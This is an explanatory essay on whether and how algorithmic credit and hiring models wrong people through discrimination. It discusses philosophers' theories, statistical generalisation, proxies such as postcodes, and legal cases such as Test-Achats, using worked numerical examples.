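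The bank's policy is a better candidate than the score. The score stays in a database, but applicants receive refusal letters, and residents can see that hardly anyone in a minority neighbourhood can get a mortgage. If banks in that town once refused the minority openly, residents could reasonably take this pattern to send the same message. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni argues that indirect discrimination can express disregard or indifference, and a bank that knew about the pattern and did nothing would fit that description.

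*Algorithmic Microaggressions* (McClure and Wald 2022) argues that algorithms can inflict microaggressions, the small everyday slights that members of marginalised groups encounter. This idea fits an insulting photo label or search suggestion better than a credit score, because people see the label or suggestion themselves.

Hellman can object to the bank's refusals even if they demean nobody. She applies the idea of demeaning only to direct discrimination and explains the wrong of indirect discrimination by the duty not to compound injustice. She also holds that only someone with power over another person can demean them. Moreau and Reinhardt reject this condition. Moreau's counterexample is a male student who excludes a female classmate from a study group because of her sex. A bank plainly has power over people who need loans, so the condition matters more for the software company, which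 may never deal with them.

Eidelson doubts that social meaning has any moral importance of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a tourist who utters a slur in a foreign language without knowing what it means. If the slur hurts nobody and he isn't to blame for his ignorance, it isn't clear that he has done anything wrong. If it does hurt someone, or he should have known better, then harm or disrespect explains the wrong. A model is in a similar position to the tourist, except that it can never learn what its outputs mean to people.

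Sangiovanni replies that demeaning treatment does a distinct kind of harm. Because of what it means, it denies people the recognition from others that they need to value themselves. This reply works for a letter whose message an applicant can understand, but less well for a score she never learns about.

Reinhardt gives a different answer, drawing on Kant. She argues that everyone is owed respect, so demeaning a person violates a duty whatever the consequences. She leaves open who has this duty when an algorithm draws the distinction, and whether bystanders must respond. Her version of the demeaning view therefore has the same problem as Eidelson's, because applying it still requires identifying the people responsible for what the model does.

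### Which of Moreau's three wrongs need an attitude?

Moreau thinks that wrongful discrimination always fails to treat people as equals, but can do so in three different ways. In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of *Faces of Inequality*, she argues that any one of them is enough to make discrimination wrongful, and she gives a case for each.

- *Subordination*: a practice helps to keep a group in a lower position across society, with less power and more censure, or marks its members as inferior. Toronto's transit vehicles displayed sketches of supposedly typical passengers that made visible minorities invisible. This cost nobody a job or a service, but Moreau thinks it subordinated those groups.
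- *Loss of deliberative freedom*: people cannot decide how to live without treating a trait, such as their race, as a cost. The new owner of a Canadian resort kept saying that he would rather employ ethnically Chinese staff than the white staff he had, because he thought they wouldn't demand overtime pay. White workers are not a subordinated group, but their race became a burden to them.
- *Denial of a basic good*: people lack something they need in order to be, and be seen as, equals in their society. When several French towns banned dwarf-tossing, Manuel Wackenheim lost the only work open to him in the area. Moreau suggests that the bans may have wronged him even if they raised the standing of people with dwarfism and freed them from ridicule.

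The resort owner had an objectionable attitude, but the wrong to his staff was the burden on them. None of the three wrongs requires ill will, and Moreau's examples of wrongful discriminators include people who don't realise there is anything to investigate. The bank could therefore commit any of these wrongs through its model, depending on facts about the society around it.

Subordination is the easiest of the three to establish. Moreau points to practices that look neutral but suit the circumstances of a dominant group. If most of the majority have salaries and bank loans, while the minority rely on casual work and informal savings clubs, a model trained mainly on the majority's records may treat reliable minority borrowers as unknown risks. Each refusal then makes it harder for them to buy homes and start businesses, which helps keep the group's standing low even if nobody thinks badly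 of them.

Deliberative freedom depends on what applicants know. A woman who has no idea that the bank's model disadvantages her group cannot take its effects into account when she decides where to live. Once rumours spread that lenders study addresses and shopping habits, she may start avoiding certain shops or a neighbourhood she likes. Secrecy can therefore protect this freedom at first and later damage it, because people who don't know which habits count may worry about all of them.

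A loan from one particular bank is probably not a basic good. Moreau says the same about a particular job, although having some job may be a basic good. But access to credit could be a basic good in a society where people need it to own a home. If every lender bought the same model, they could together deny someone that access. Similarly, dwarf-tossing was the only work open to Wackenheim in the area, and when the French towns all banned it, he was left with none.

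Moreau's critics argue that her three wrongs are really one. A good seems to be basic because people without it have a lower standing, and race is constantly on someone's mind only if it counts against them in many parts of life. Denying people basic goods and infringing their deliberative freedom therefore both look like aspects of subordination. Moreau's best reply is the resort case, in which the white workers lost deliberative freedom without being subordinated. This reply succeeds only if a burden in a single workplace is serious enough to infringe that freedom. If it is, a single bank's model might also infringe someone's deliberative freedom, and the theory would imply that many more lenders act wrongly than it first appears to.

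A deeper difficulty is explaining why subordination is wrong. If it is wrong because life in a subordinated group goes badly, Moreau's view is closer to a harm-based account. It is closer to Eidelson's if subordination is wrong because it disrespects people's equal status. Her account of indirect discrimination favours the explanation based on respect. She compares indirect discrimination to negligence, in which people fail to treat the disadvantaged group's interests as being as important as their own or other people's. On this account, the bank's managers still need not bear anyone ill will, but they would be at fault for how they deliberated, even though a model produced the disadvantage.

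### Where the theories divide over the lender

If the bank ignored the minority's interests and its refusals widened the gap between the groups for little gain, Khaitan, Lippert-Rasmussen, Eidelson and Moreau could all condemn it. They disagree when there is only carelessness or only harm.

Suppose a careless bank tests its model only on majority applicants because its managers don't think the minority is worth the cost. By luck, every minority applicant it refuses gets an equally good loan elsewhere the same day. The managers of a careful bank study the refusals and give everyone's interests due weight, but its model still leaves the minority further behind.

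| View | Does the careless bank act wrongly? | Does the careful bank act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|
| Khaitan | Probably not, unless the refusals have an adverse expressive effect | Yes, unless the model is a proportionate way of limiting losses |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | Not because of harm done, though the risk may count against it | Yes, if another policy would produce more moral value |
| Eidelson on disrespect | Yes | No |
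| Hellman on demeaning | Only if its conduct has a demeaning social meaning | Only if its conduct has a demeaning social meaning |
| Moreau | Probably not, unless it marks the minority as inferior | Yes, if it unjustifiably subordinates the minority or commits either of the other two wrongs |

Khaitan, Lippert-Rasmussen and Moreau look mainly at what a lender does to people's lives, so an auditor could get much of the evidence their theories require from data on refusals and the effects of those refusals. To apply Eidelson's test, the auditor would also need minutes of the meetings where managers chose the model and decided how to test it.

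Eidelson thinks the careful bank is still open to criticism. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he argues that the main problem with accurate predictions is the group inequality they reproduce, and he cites Khaitan on the damage such inequality does. But he treats this as an objection to the bank's effect on society, separate from any personal wrong to the people it refuses.

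The theories also differ over what a refused applicant can ask for. Khaitan's duty not to discriminate lets her bring a claim in her own name. Moreau would give her a personal claim if the refusal infringed her deliberative freedom, denied her a basic good or marked her out as inferior. If the bank only contributed to her group's subordination, Moreau thinks the remedy is to change the policy for the future, and that no individual member has a special claim to compensation. Lippert-Rasmussen's principle only ranks outcomes, so it gives her no claim of her own.

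## Is it wrong to judge people by statistics about others?

A woman who has never missed a payment may have a simpler complaint than any of these theories describe, which is that the bank refused her because other people missed theirs. Economists and philosophers use the term "statistical discrimination" for treating a person worse because of a statistical generalisation about a group they belong to. The group need not be socially salient. In an example from Binns, an employer rejects a smoker because smokers tend to be less productive.

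Every predictive model infers something about one person from data about others. Binns points out that if this alone wronged people, it would count against using such models at all. The complaint can therefore guide choices only if it rules out some generalisations but not others.

### What the complaint could mean

In the spring of 1965, the managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told staff not to serve troublemakers among its young gay customers. The staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. The Janus Society, a gay rights group, handed out leaflets saying that it cared about "the worth of an individual" and how that person behaved. Beeghly (2018) uses the case in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* to test several versions of the complaint that someone was not treated as an individual.

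The staff may have relied on a false generalisation, but the protesters would still have had a complaint if gay teenagers really had been rowdier on average, because a quiet one would have been refused service for what others did. Judging people by group membership is not always wrong, however. Beeghly imagines a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who approaches a stranger in uniform, expecting a shop employee to help her. The child judges the stranger by group membership and does nothing wrong.

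People also complain of being treated as a number, and the complaint seems to fit risk scores. But numbering people isn't always wrong. The US government numbered the Japanese American families it interned during the Second World War, but lecturers also number exam scripts to mark them fairly. Beeghly's remaining suggestion is that it is wrong to treat someone as *merely* one of a type, by being unwilling to see anything more in them. On that view, the staff at Dewey's would have done nothing wrong if they had been willing to change their minds about the customers they turned away.

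The legal theorist Frederick Schauer doubts that judging people by statistics about others is wrong in general. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he defends the use of statistically sound generalisations that have exceptions. He argues, in part, that supposedly individual evidence is statistical too. If Binns's employer stops asking about smoking and sets applicants a test instead, he still has to generalise from test scores to performance at work. Unless the test is perfect, some people who fail it would have been good at the job. Similarly, the woman's spotless credit record counts in her favour only because people with such records seldom default.

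Schauer also thinks that fairness sometimes requires ignoring differences between people. In discussing his view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that airports scan every passenger's bag, even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden.

His argument shows that nobody can judge people without generalising, but some generalisations may still be worse than others. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, accepts that perfectly individual assessment is impossible. It still objects to a fire service excluding all women because fewer of them meet its strength requirements, when the service could give every applicant a fitness test.

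### Using all the relevant evidence

Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *Nothing Personal* (2007) and *We Are All Different* (2011) that statistical discrimination is not wrong in itself. In the second article, he considers whether people have a right to be treated as individuals. On one reading, this right requires decisions to rest on non-statistical evidence about the person. He rejects this reading because, much as Schauer argued, evidence that looks non-statistical also depends on generalisations.

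On the reading he proposes, which Beeghly quotes, someone treats a person as an individual if and only if the treatment takes account of "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". A bank would meet this standard if it combined group statistics with everything else it could reasonably find out, but not if it ignored a relevant group statistic. An employer could fail without generalising about any group, for example by not reading an applicant's references.

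Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about how one person relates to another into a general demand to be careful with evidence. Beeghly similarly argues that a woman who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat it as an individual but wrongs nobody. Something else has to explain why the same carelessness matters when it concerns a person.

The reading also fails to count some prejudice as wrong. Beeghly describes a man on a bus who passes the protest outside Dewey's and silently judges the protesters to be degenerate. He grew up in a sect that kept other views from him, and he cannot get off to talk to anyone. He may well be using all the information reasonably available to him, yet his judgement seems wrong.

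These objections would be serious if Lippert-Rasmussen were using the right to explain why discrimination is wrong, but he interprets the right mainly to show that statistical discrimination need not violate it. He does not think that failing to treat people as individuals is inherently wrong, and he agrees with Schauer that equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences.

### Attention to people's choices

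Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, distinguishes two senses of "treat as an individual". The first sense is to decide case by case. A footballer meant this when he praised the manager Harry Redknapp for treating everyone as an individual in training. A city that tests each dog for aggression, instead of banning certain breeds, also treats dogs as individuals in this sense. The second sense is to respect a person's individuality. A patient who says that her doctor treated her "as my weight" feels that the doctor acted as though nothing else about her mattered, and she is asking for more than a more detailed assessment.

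Individuality matters, for Eidelson, because autonomy does. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, sets two conditions for respecting it:

- *Character*: give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used her autonomy to shape her life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- *Agency*: when predicting her choices, do not disparage her capacity to make them for herself.

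Neither condition rules out statistics. A lender may consider that young men default more often than older men, as long as it also looks at how the young man applying has handled his money and doesn't treat his default as inevitable. Eidelson holds that respect may require us to consider more facts, but never to ignore true and relevant ones. Those facts can include race, because in a society with racial bias, the same exam grade may reflect more determination in a student who faced more obstacles.

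Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen would often object to the same decisions, but for different reasons. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, describe a head of admissions who discards Muhammad's college application because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Lippert-Rasmussen would object that the head ignores better evidence, such as Muhammad's CV, while Eidelson would object that the head ignores what Muhammad has made of his life.

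The two readings give different answers when the ignored evidence has nothing to do with a person's choices. An insurer might price a policy by age and ignore a blood test for an inherited condition that is already on file. It would fail Lippert-Rasmussen's standard but probably not Eidelson's, because people don't choose the conditions they inherit. A customer who overpays as a result has reason to complain, though more about the money than about disrespect.

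Munch and Knudsen doubt that treating people as individuals is a matter of respecting their autonomy, because wrongfully locking someone up violates her autonomy but doesn't obviously disregard her individuality. They propose that it means judging people by their own beliefs, desires and intentions instead of their social categories. This fits Muhammad's case well but is harder to apply to lending, because some people default after falling ill or losing their job, whatever they intended.

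Eidelson's character condition also gives limited help to people who cannot produce evidence that they differ from their group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that the philosopher David Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood struggles to show that she differs from her neighbours. A bank could give full weight to every choice on her record and still refuse her.

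### What one more variable does

A bank may not be able to satisfy everyone by collecting more information. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants with similar incomes, of whom 200 would default. As before, a repaid loan earns it £2,000 and a default costs it £6,000, so it lends to anyone with a risk below 25%. If it knows only their incomes, it estimates everyone's risk at 20% and lends to them all.

The bank then learns who moved house in the past year. Of the 200 who moved, 120 would default, a risk of 60%. Of the 800 who did not, 80 would default, a risk of 10%. The bank now refuses everyone who moved.

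Finally, it asks the movers why they moved. Only 10 of the 80 who moved for a new job would default, so it lends to them. Of the 120 who moved for other reasons, 110 would default.

| Information used | Reliable borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| Income and whether they moved | 80 | 80 | 84% |
| Income, whether they moved and why | 10 | 90 | 90% |

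Adding the first new variable makes the bank more accurate overall, but 80 reliable borrowers lose their loans. Asking for reasons restores 70 of those loans. The extra detail makes the bank's estimates more accurate for most applicants, but it raises the estimated risk of the other ten borrowers from 60% to 92%, even though they are reliable too.

### Four faults, and what a harm-based account makes of them

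Objections to judging people by statistics can refer to several different faults. According to the summary in Lever (2016), *Statistical Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen holds that when statistical discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of some other feature of the treatment or of the reasons for it. The verdicts on the following cases are inferences from his principle of producing the most moral value.

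Some generalisations are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The bank's model learns that the name predicts default, so the bank refuses a new Jamila who would have repaid. She loses a loan, the bank loses a customer, and nobody gains enough to offset these losses. A harm-based account condemns the refusal because of the losses, not because the generalisation is false. Creel and Hellman similarly argue that an arbitrary rule like this is not a moral concern in itself, but can become one if it prevents Jamila from borrowing anywhere.

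Other generalisations are true but coarser than the available evidence. The bank that refuses everyone who moved house relies on a real pattern, but it could ask for their reasons. Before the cost of the enquiry, asking would raise its profit by £80,000, or £400 for each of the 200 movers. If the enquiry costs £600 per mover, a bank interested only in profit won't make it. But another 70 reliable borrowers would also get loans. If each loan is worth £2,000 to the borrower, and we ignore the harm of default to borrowers, the total gain is £220,000, or £1,100 per mover. On a harm-based account, the bank should therefore make the enquiry. The case is stronger if the movers are poor, and it fails if the enquiry costs £5,000 per mover.

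Even an accurate and detailed generalisation can do serious harm. Lever discusses police who stop and search members of a group with a higher crime rate. Most people in any group commit no crimes, and these searches mainly burden people who are already disadvantaged. Random or universal searches can also deter crime. On a harm-based account, accuracy affects how much good the searches do, but it doesn't justify them if another policy would do better overall.

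The last fault is that a generalisation may be accurate but rest on a protected trait. For example, an employer may avoid hiring women of childbearing age because they are more likely to take maternity leave. Lever thinks the real objection is that the employer penalises women for their fertility although men are generally involved in pregnancies too, not that some women can't or don't want to have children. On a harm-based account, the practice can be wrong because women lose a large share of the available jobs if most employers reason this way. But as Lippert-Rasmussen accepts, such an account gives no reason to object to the use of sex as such.

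### Why the law can forbid an accurate generalisation

Insurance is a hard case for anyone who thinks that only false or careless generalisations are wrong. A European directive of 2004 required equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but Article 5(2) let member states make an exception. According to Out-Law News, the exception allowed proportionate differences where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used the exception. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (*Test-Achats*, 2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

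The Court reasoned narrowly that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations with regard to insurance, so an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's own purpose. This argument did not depend on any fault in the actuarial data. *Injustice by Generalization*, a commentary on the case, attributes part of the difficulty to inconsistent drafting. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had argued more broadly that only clearly demonstrable biological differences could justify treating the sexes differently, and that it was inappropriate to focus on sex when so many other factors affect the risk. A better model could answer her second point, which is an objection to coarseness, but the Court's argument would apply however good the model was.

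Such a rule moves money from men to women when it applies to annuities, which pay a fixed income for life. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women each pay £100,000 at retirement, and that the men live another 20 years on average and the women another 25. Ignoring interest and costs, an insurer that sets payments by sex can pay each man £5,000 a year and each woman £4,000. An insurer that cannot do this pays everyone about £4,444. The average woman therefore gains about £11,000 over her retirement, and the average man loses the same amount.

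The first scheme gives each sex back what it paid in, which might seem fairer, but it does so only on average. A woman who dies after ten years receives £40,000, while a man who lives for 30 years receives £150,000. The scheme treats each of them according to a true fact about a group, which is a poor guide to how long either will live.

Khaitan's theory gives a general reason why the law may forbid accurate generalisations, though its application to insurance is an inference. If discrimination law exists to reduce lasting gaps between groups, a ban that covered only false generalisations would achieve too little. An employer who wrongly believes that women are bad at a job loses good staff to his competitors, so he has some reason to change. An employer who correctly predicts that women will take more leave may save money by acting on that prediction, which gives his competitors a reason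 to copy him. Accurate generalisations can therefore keep a group behind. Banning them makes employers bear some of the costs that would otherwise fall on women.

*Test-Achats* fits this theory only partly. Equal annuities help women, but equal premiums can make them pay more for life or car insurance, where insurers often regard them as the lower risk. A defender of Khaitan could say that a simple rule against pricing by sex reduces women's disadvantage overall, or makes it less acceptable to judge people by sex in other areas of life. Both claims need evidence. The Court relied on neither, and reasoned instead from equal treatment, which protects men as much as women.

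A harm-based account gives no reason to prefer equal premiums for their own sake. On that account, the transfer in the annuity example would be justified if the women were poorer than the men, and unjustified if they were richer. A supporter of Eidelson could not easily call the separate rates disrespectful either, since sex is relevant to how long people live and the insurer may have no better evidence. The best argument against separate rates is based on the wider effects of letting companies sort people by sex.

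### From one stereotype to thousands of features

*Differences That Make a Difference* presents intuitive stereotyping, old-fashioned statistics and computational profiling as variants of the same practice. But a model with thousands of features clearly improves on a single stereotype in some respects. The staff at Dewey's looked at a customer's appearance and ignored everything else about him. A lender that considers years of rent, wages and savings can tell apart people whom a stereotype would group together, so an applicant has less reason to complain that the judgment is too coarse.

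Such a model still judges her by other people. Even 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, so if a bank has a million past customers, most new applicants will not exactly match any of them. The model has to estimate her risk from people who resemble her in only some ways. It also has to learn from other people's records which resemblances should count, and it can pick up accidents like the one involving Jamila.

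The generalisation the bank is relying on is also harder to identify. The staff at Dewey's thought that gay teenagers caused trouble, and a customer could at least reply that he never had. A model may combine hundreds of weak patterns, none of which anyone would recognise as a stereotype. Even if the bank removes a protected trait from the data, other features may act as proxies for it. If the records reflect past injustice, adding more of them won't necessarily help.

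Eidelson's character condition also becomes harder to interpret. Many of the features may record real choices, such as paying rent on time or buying a particular phone. A model weights those choices by how well they predict default, so the phone could count for more than years of paying rent on time. If "reasonable weight" means predictive weight, the model may meet the condition better than any loan officer. If it depends on how much a choice reveals about the person's life and values, even an accurate model could fail.

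The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that finely personalised systems also raise worries about privacy. An applicant might prefer a rough judgement based on her payment history to an accurate one that uses her messages and movements. Lippert-Rasmussen's reading is compatible with that preference, because under it a lender should use only information that is reasonably available, and it isn't reasonable to buy her location data just because the lender could.

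## Can an algorithm discriminate by a trait it never sees?

Banks and employers often try to make a model fair by deleting race and sex from its data. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) describes this approach, "fairness through unawareness", as still dominant. But the remaining data can contain much of the same information. Amazon retired a recruitment tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's" (*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*). In 2015, ProPublica investigated The Princeton Review, a tutoring company that set its prices by postcode (cited in Zuiderveen Borgesius's teaching materials on discrimination law). The same course cost $6,600 in some areas and $8,400 in others, and the company was almost twice as likely to quote Asian customers a higher price.

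### What a postcode or a college can reveal

Suppose a bank lends in a town with two postcodes, North and South. Landlords in North once refused tenants from an ethnic minority, and most of the minority still live in South. The bank has 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 800, of whom 320 would default | 200, of whom 20 would default |
| Majority applicants | 200, of whom 80 would default | 800, of whom 80 would default |

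A model that uses only postcodes estimates the risk of default at 40% in South and 10% in North. If the bank lends only when the risk is below 25%, as before, it refuses everyone in South, which is 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses 73% of the minority and 14% of the majority. Adding ethnicity to the data would not change any decision, because the two groups default equally often within each postcode.

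A women's college can reveal someone's sex in a different way. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 of the women attended the college. Managers rated 60% of the men as successful but only 40% of the women, whichever college they had attended. The model is not given anyone's sex, but 40% of the college's graduates were rated successful, compared with 51% of everyone else, so it gives the college's graduates lower scores. Attending the college predicts the ratings only because its graduates are women, and it provides no information about how well they work.

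Deleting the college from the data would not solve the problem for long, because the model could use membership of a women's sports team instead. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, stresses that such a system has no wish to discriminate. It uses whatever predicts the outcome, and when one proxy is unavailable it uses another that may work slightly less well.

### Tests for a proxy

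People need to know what makes one trait a proxy for another before they can remove the proxies. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson calls this question the "hard proxy problem", and Hellman compares several answers.

The simplest test for a proxy is how strongly it correlates with the trait, but this can understate how reliably the proxy picks out members of a group. In the bank's town, the correlation between postcode and ethnicity is 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation between the college and sex is only 0.23, so by this measure postcode is the better proxy. Yet every graduate of the college is a woman, whereas a fifth of the applicants in South belong to the majority. The college's correlation is low only because most women studied elsewhere, and that does not help the women who went there.

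The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz propose a test for proxies. As Hellman explains it, a trait is a proxy for sex if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with sex. The test is whether the trait still predicts the outcome among people of the same sex. The college is a proxy, because its graduates did exactly as well as other women. The postcode is not a proxy for ethnicity, because within each ethnic group people in South default four times as often as people in North. Hellman makes the same point about real postcodes, which predict repayment partly through wealth and income. This result is awkward because redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, is a standard example of discrimination by proxy.

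Under one version of a historical test, which Hellman proposed and later criticised, a trait is a proxy if past discrimination or injustice explains its correlation with the protected trait. The postcode in redlining is a proxy on this test, as expected, because landlords' discrimination explains its correlation with race. The college might also be one if its founders set it up because other colleges refused women, but not if they just preferred to teach women. On Johnson's version, a trait is a proxy if a chain of causes that began with discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does, whether or not it correlates with the protected trait today.

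But historical tests miss other cases. In one that Hellman takes from Prince and Schwarcz, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, and the insurer's model instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it indicates who has the gene, so it seems a clear proxy. Yet people would join such a group for comfort and advice even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

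In American constitutional law, whether a neutral rule discriminates depends on the intention behind it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By that test, machine learning would involve almost no proxies, since engineers rarely program a system to find one.

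Hellman thinks each of these tests captures one way people use the word "proxy", and that no further fact about proxies shows which is right. The important question is whether we should treat a decision based on the proxy as if it were based on the protected trait. The answer depends on what "because of" means in the definition of discrimination and on why the law protects certain traits. Hellman reads "because of" causally and thinks traits such as race and sex are protected because decisions based on them are especially likely to demean people. So for her a proxy must be causally connected to the protected trait, and excluding people based on the proxy must express much the same thing as excluding them based on the trait.

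| Test | Is the postcode a proxy for ethnicity? | Is the college a proxy for sex? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of correlation | Yes, fairly strong | Weak, although all its graduates are women |
| Predicts only through the correlation | No | Yes |
| Past injustice explains the correlation | Yes | Depends on why the college exists |
| Someone chose it to select by the trait | No | No |
| Hellman's expressive test | Plausibly | Yes |

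Hellman applies only her own test to a women's college, so the other verdicts in that column are inferences. Her test seems right about the college, since most people know what excluding its graduates conveys. It is less helpful with a model that infers people's sex from hundreds of details about their spending. That combination of details has no public meaning, so under Hellman's test it might not be a proxy, even if it sorted people almost perfectly by sex.

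### Direct, indirect or neither

On one view, discrimination is direct when the rule or decision itself represents the trait, whatever its maker intended. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen tests this view on four imaginary hiring systems. Two use sex as a feature, and two use only features that predict job performance because they correlate with sex. In each pair, one employer wants to avoid hiring women and the other has no such aim. Thomsen thinks the systems that use sex discriminate directly and the others indirectly. An employer who picks features in order to exclude women also discriminates directly, but he does so when he chooses the system.

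Thomsen describes another employer, who favours applicants from particular schools and with particular hobbies because he believes this will keep women out. His information is out of date, and the policy doesn't disadvantage women. His choice is sexist, but the policy doesn't discriminate against women, even indirectly, which is why it helps to separate the choice from the system.

Thomsen also denies that direct discrimination is always stronger. In one imaginary model, being a woman moves a person's score by only 2 points, while another feature can move it by 100. In a second model, a feature correlated with sex can move the score by 5,000. But these models predict different outcomes. Thomsen acknowledges that if two accurate models predict the same outcome, a feature useful only as a proxy for sex won't get more weight than sex itself would.

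It seems strange to call discrimination indirect when a model has nothing left to learn from the trait. In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) define a perfect proxy for race as a combination of variables so informative that adding race would not change anyone's risk classification. The postcode in the bank's town meets this definition for ethnicity, though it isn't a proxy at all on Prince and Schwarcz's test. It does so even though 200 minority applicants live in the favoured area and 200 majority applicants live in the other. A proxy would be perfect in a stricter sense if it picked out every member of a group and nobody else. A system with such a proxy could treat people exactly as if it had their race on file.

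Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen add a third category, "non-direct" discrimination, alongside direct and indirect discrimination. They think it covers important kinds of algorithmic discrimination, including discrimination by proxy, and some cases of implicit bias. The category is attractive for strict perfect proxies because a system that uses one doesn't represent race, yet its effect tracks race more closely than the effect of a height rule tracks sex. But a third category needs a second boundary. If a proxy that matches race in every case is non-direct and one that matches it in 60% of cases is indirect, defenders of the category have to explain where the change happens and why it matters.

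Some lawyers think no new category is needed, because existing law already treats certain proxies as direct discrimination. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that scholars have read direct discrimination too narrowly, and that some common algorithms may discriminate directly. They rely partly on a 2009 UK Supreme Court ruling on admissions to JFS, a Jewish school in London. In a passage Kelly-Lyth quotes, Lord Mance said that a decision can be directly discriminatory either because its ground is "inherently racial", however good the motive, or because the decision-maker's reason was "subjectively racial". A model has no subjective reasons, but its criteria might still be inherently based on race or sex.

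Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, develop the inherent kind for algorithms. They would ask whether the model's features can stand in for a protected trait, and whether the model uses them that way. The women's college seems to meet both conditions, but the postcode probably doesn't, because many people in South belong to the majority. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, read direct discrimination much more narrowly. They count discrimination as direct only if the decision-maker regards the protected trait as a reason for the adverse treatment. Few algorithms would discriminate directly on that reading.

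Thomsen separately questions whether a model's output disadvantages any group at all. He imagines a system that uses sex and ethnicity to diagnose a dangerous disease more accurately. In one society, doctors treat the people it identifies as ill, and everyone benefits. In another, a racist and sexist dystopia, the authorities kill women and members of ethnic minorities who test positive. The system gives the same diagnoses in both societies, so Thomsen suggests that it discriminates *between* groups but not *against* any of them. On this view, people discriminate against a group when they use the output to harm its members.

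This is a good reason to examine what people do with a score, but it doesn't show that the model is never the problem. In Thomsen's example, knowing patients' sex and ethnicity makes the diagnoses better for everyone. But if engineers trained the system mostly on men and it missed the disease in many women, women would do worse even if their doctors meant well. And when a bank lets a model refuse applicants automatically, the only human decision to blame is the earlier one to set it up that way.

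### Are correlated traits part of race or sex?

So far, we have treated sex and ethnicity as separate from the features correlated with them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, challenge that separation. Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the most competitive departments. A standard causal diagram of the case has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which also affects admission. Researchers interpret the direct arrow as discrimination and the path through choice of department as something else.

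To separate the two routes, they must assume that each arrow could change while the others stayed the same. They can then ask what would happen if a woman applied to the same department but the university recorded her as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this treats sex as a bodily trait that comes first and has social effects afterwards. In their view, many of those supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If a society expects women to study some subjects and not others, that expectation may be part of what it is to be a woman there. Without any such facts, sex would be only a physical difference, and it would be hard to explain why discrimination by sex is worse than discrimination by earlobe shape.

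Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, applies a similar view to algorithms. On this "thick constructivist" account, some correlations that a model finds reveal part of what it is, socially, to be black, rather than something that merely accompanies being black. A decision based on them can therefore be based on race, even if race never appears in the data.

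If living in South partly constitutes membership of the minority, the bank arguably refuses people there because of their ethnicity. Yet it also refuses 200 majority applicants for living there, and it would be odd to say that their ethnicity counted against them. A constructivist can answer that only some correlated traits are constitutive, but then she needs a theory of which ones are. Hellman suggests that the law can sometimes avoid the question. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, it doesn't matter in practice whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it, as long as the law treats both in the same way.

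The constructivist view also casts doubt on counterfactual tests, which estimate how someone would have fared if their race alone had been different. In a well-known experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs under typically black or typically white names, and the names affected how often employers called back. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) defends such tests against an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann. The experimenters changed a signal of race rather than race itself, replacing the name with one the applicant might plausibly have had if he had been white.

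Weinberger argues that this works even if race is a social construct. The value of an authentic painting is also socially constructed. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an authentic painting to see how its price changes, but can describe an authentic painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity is still more than the label, and race can likewise be more than the signals by which people recognise it.

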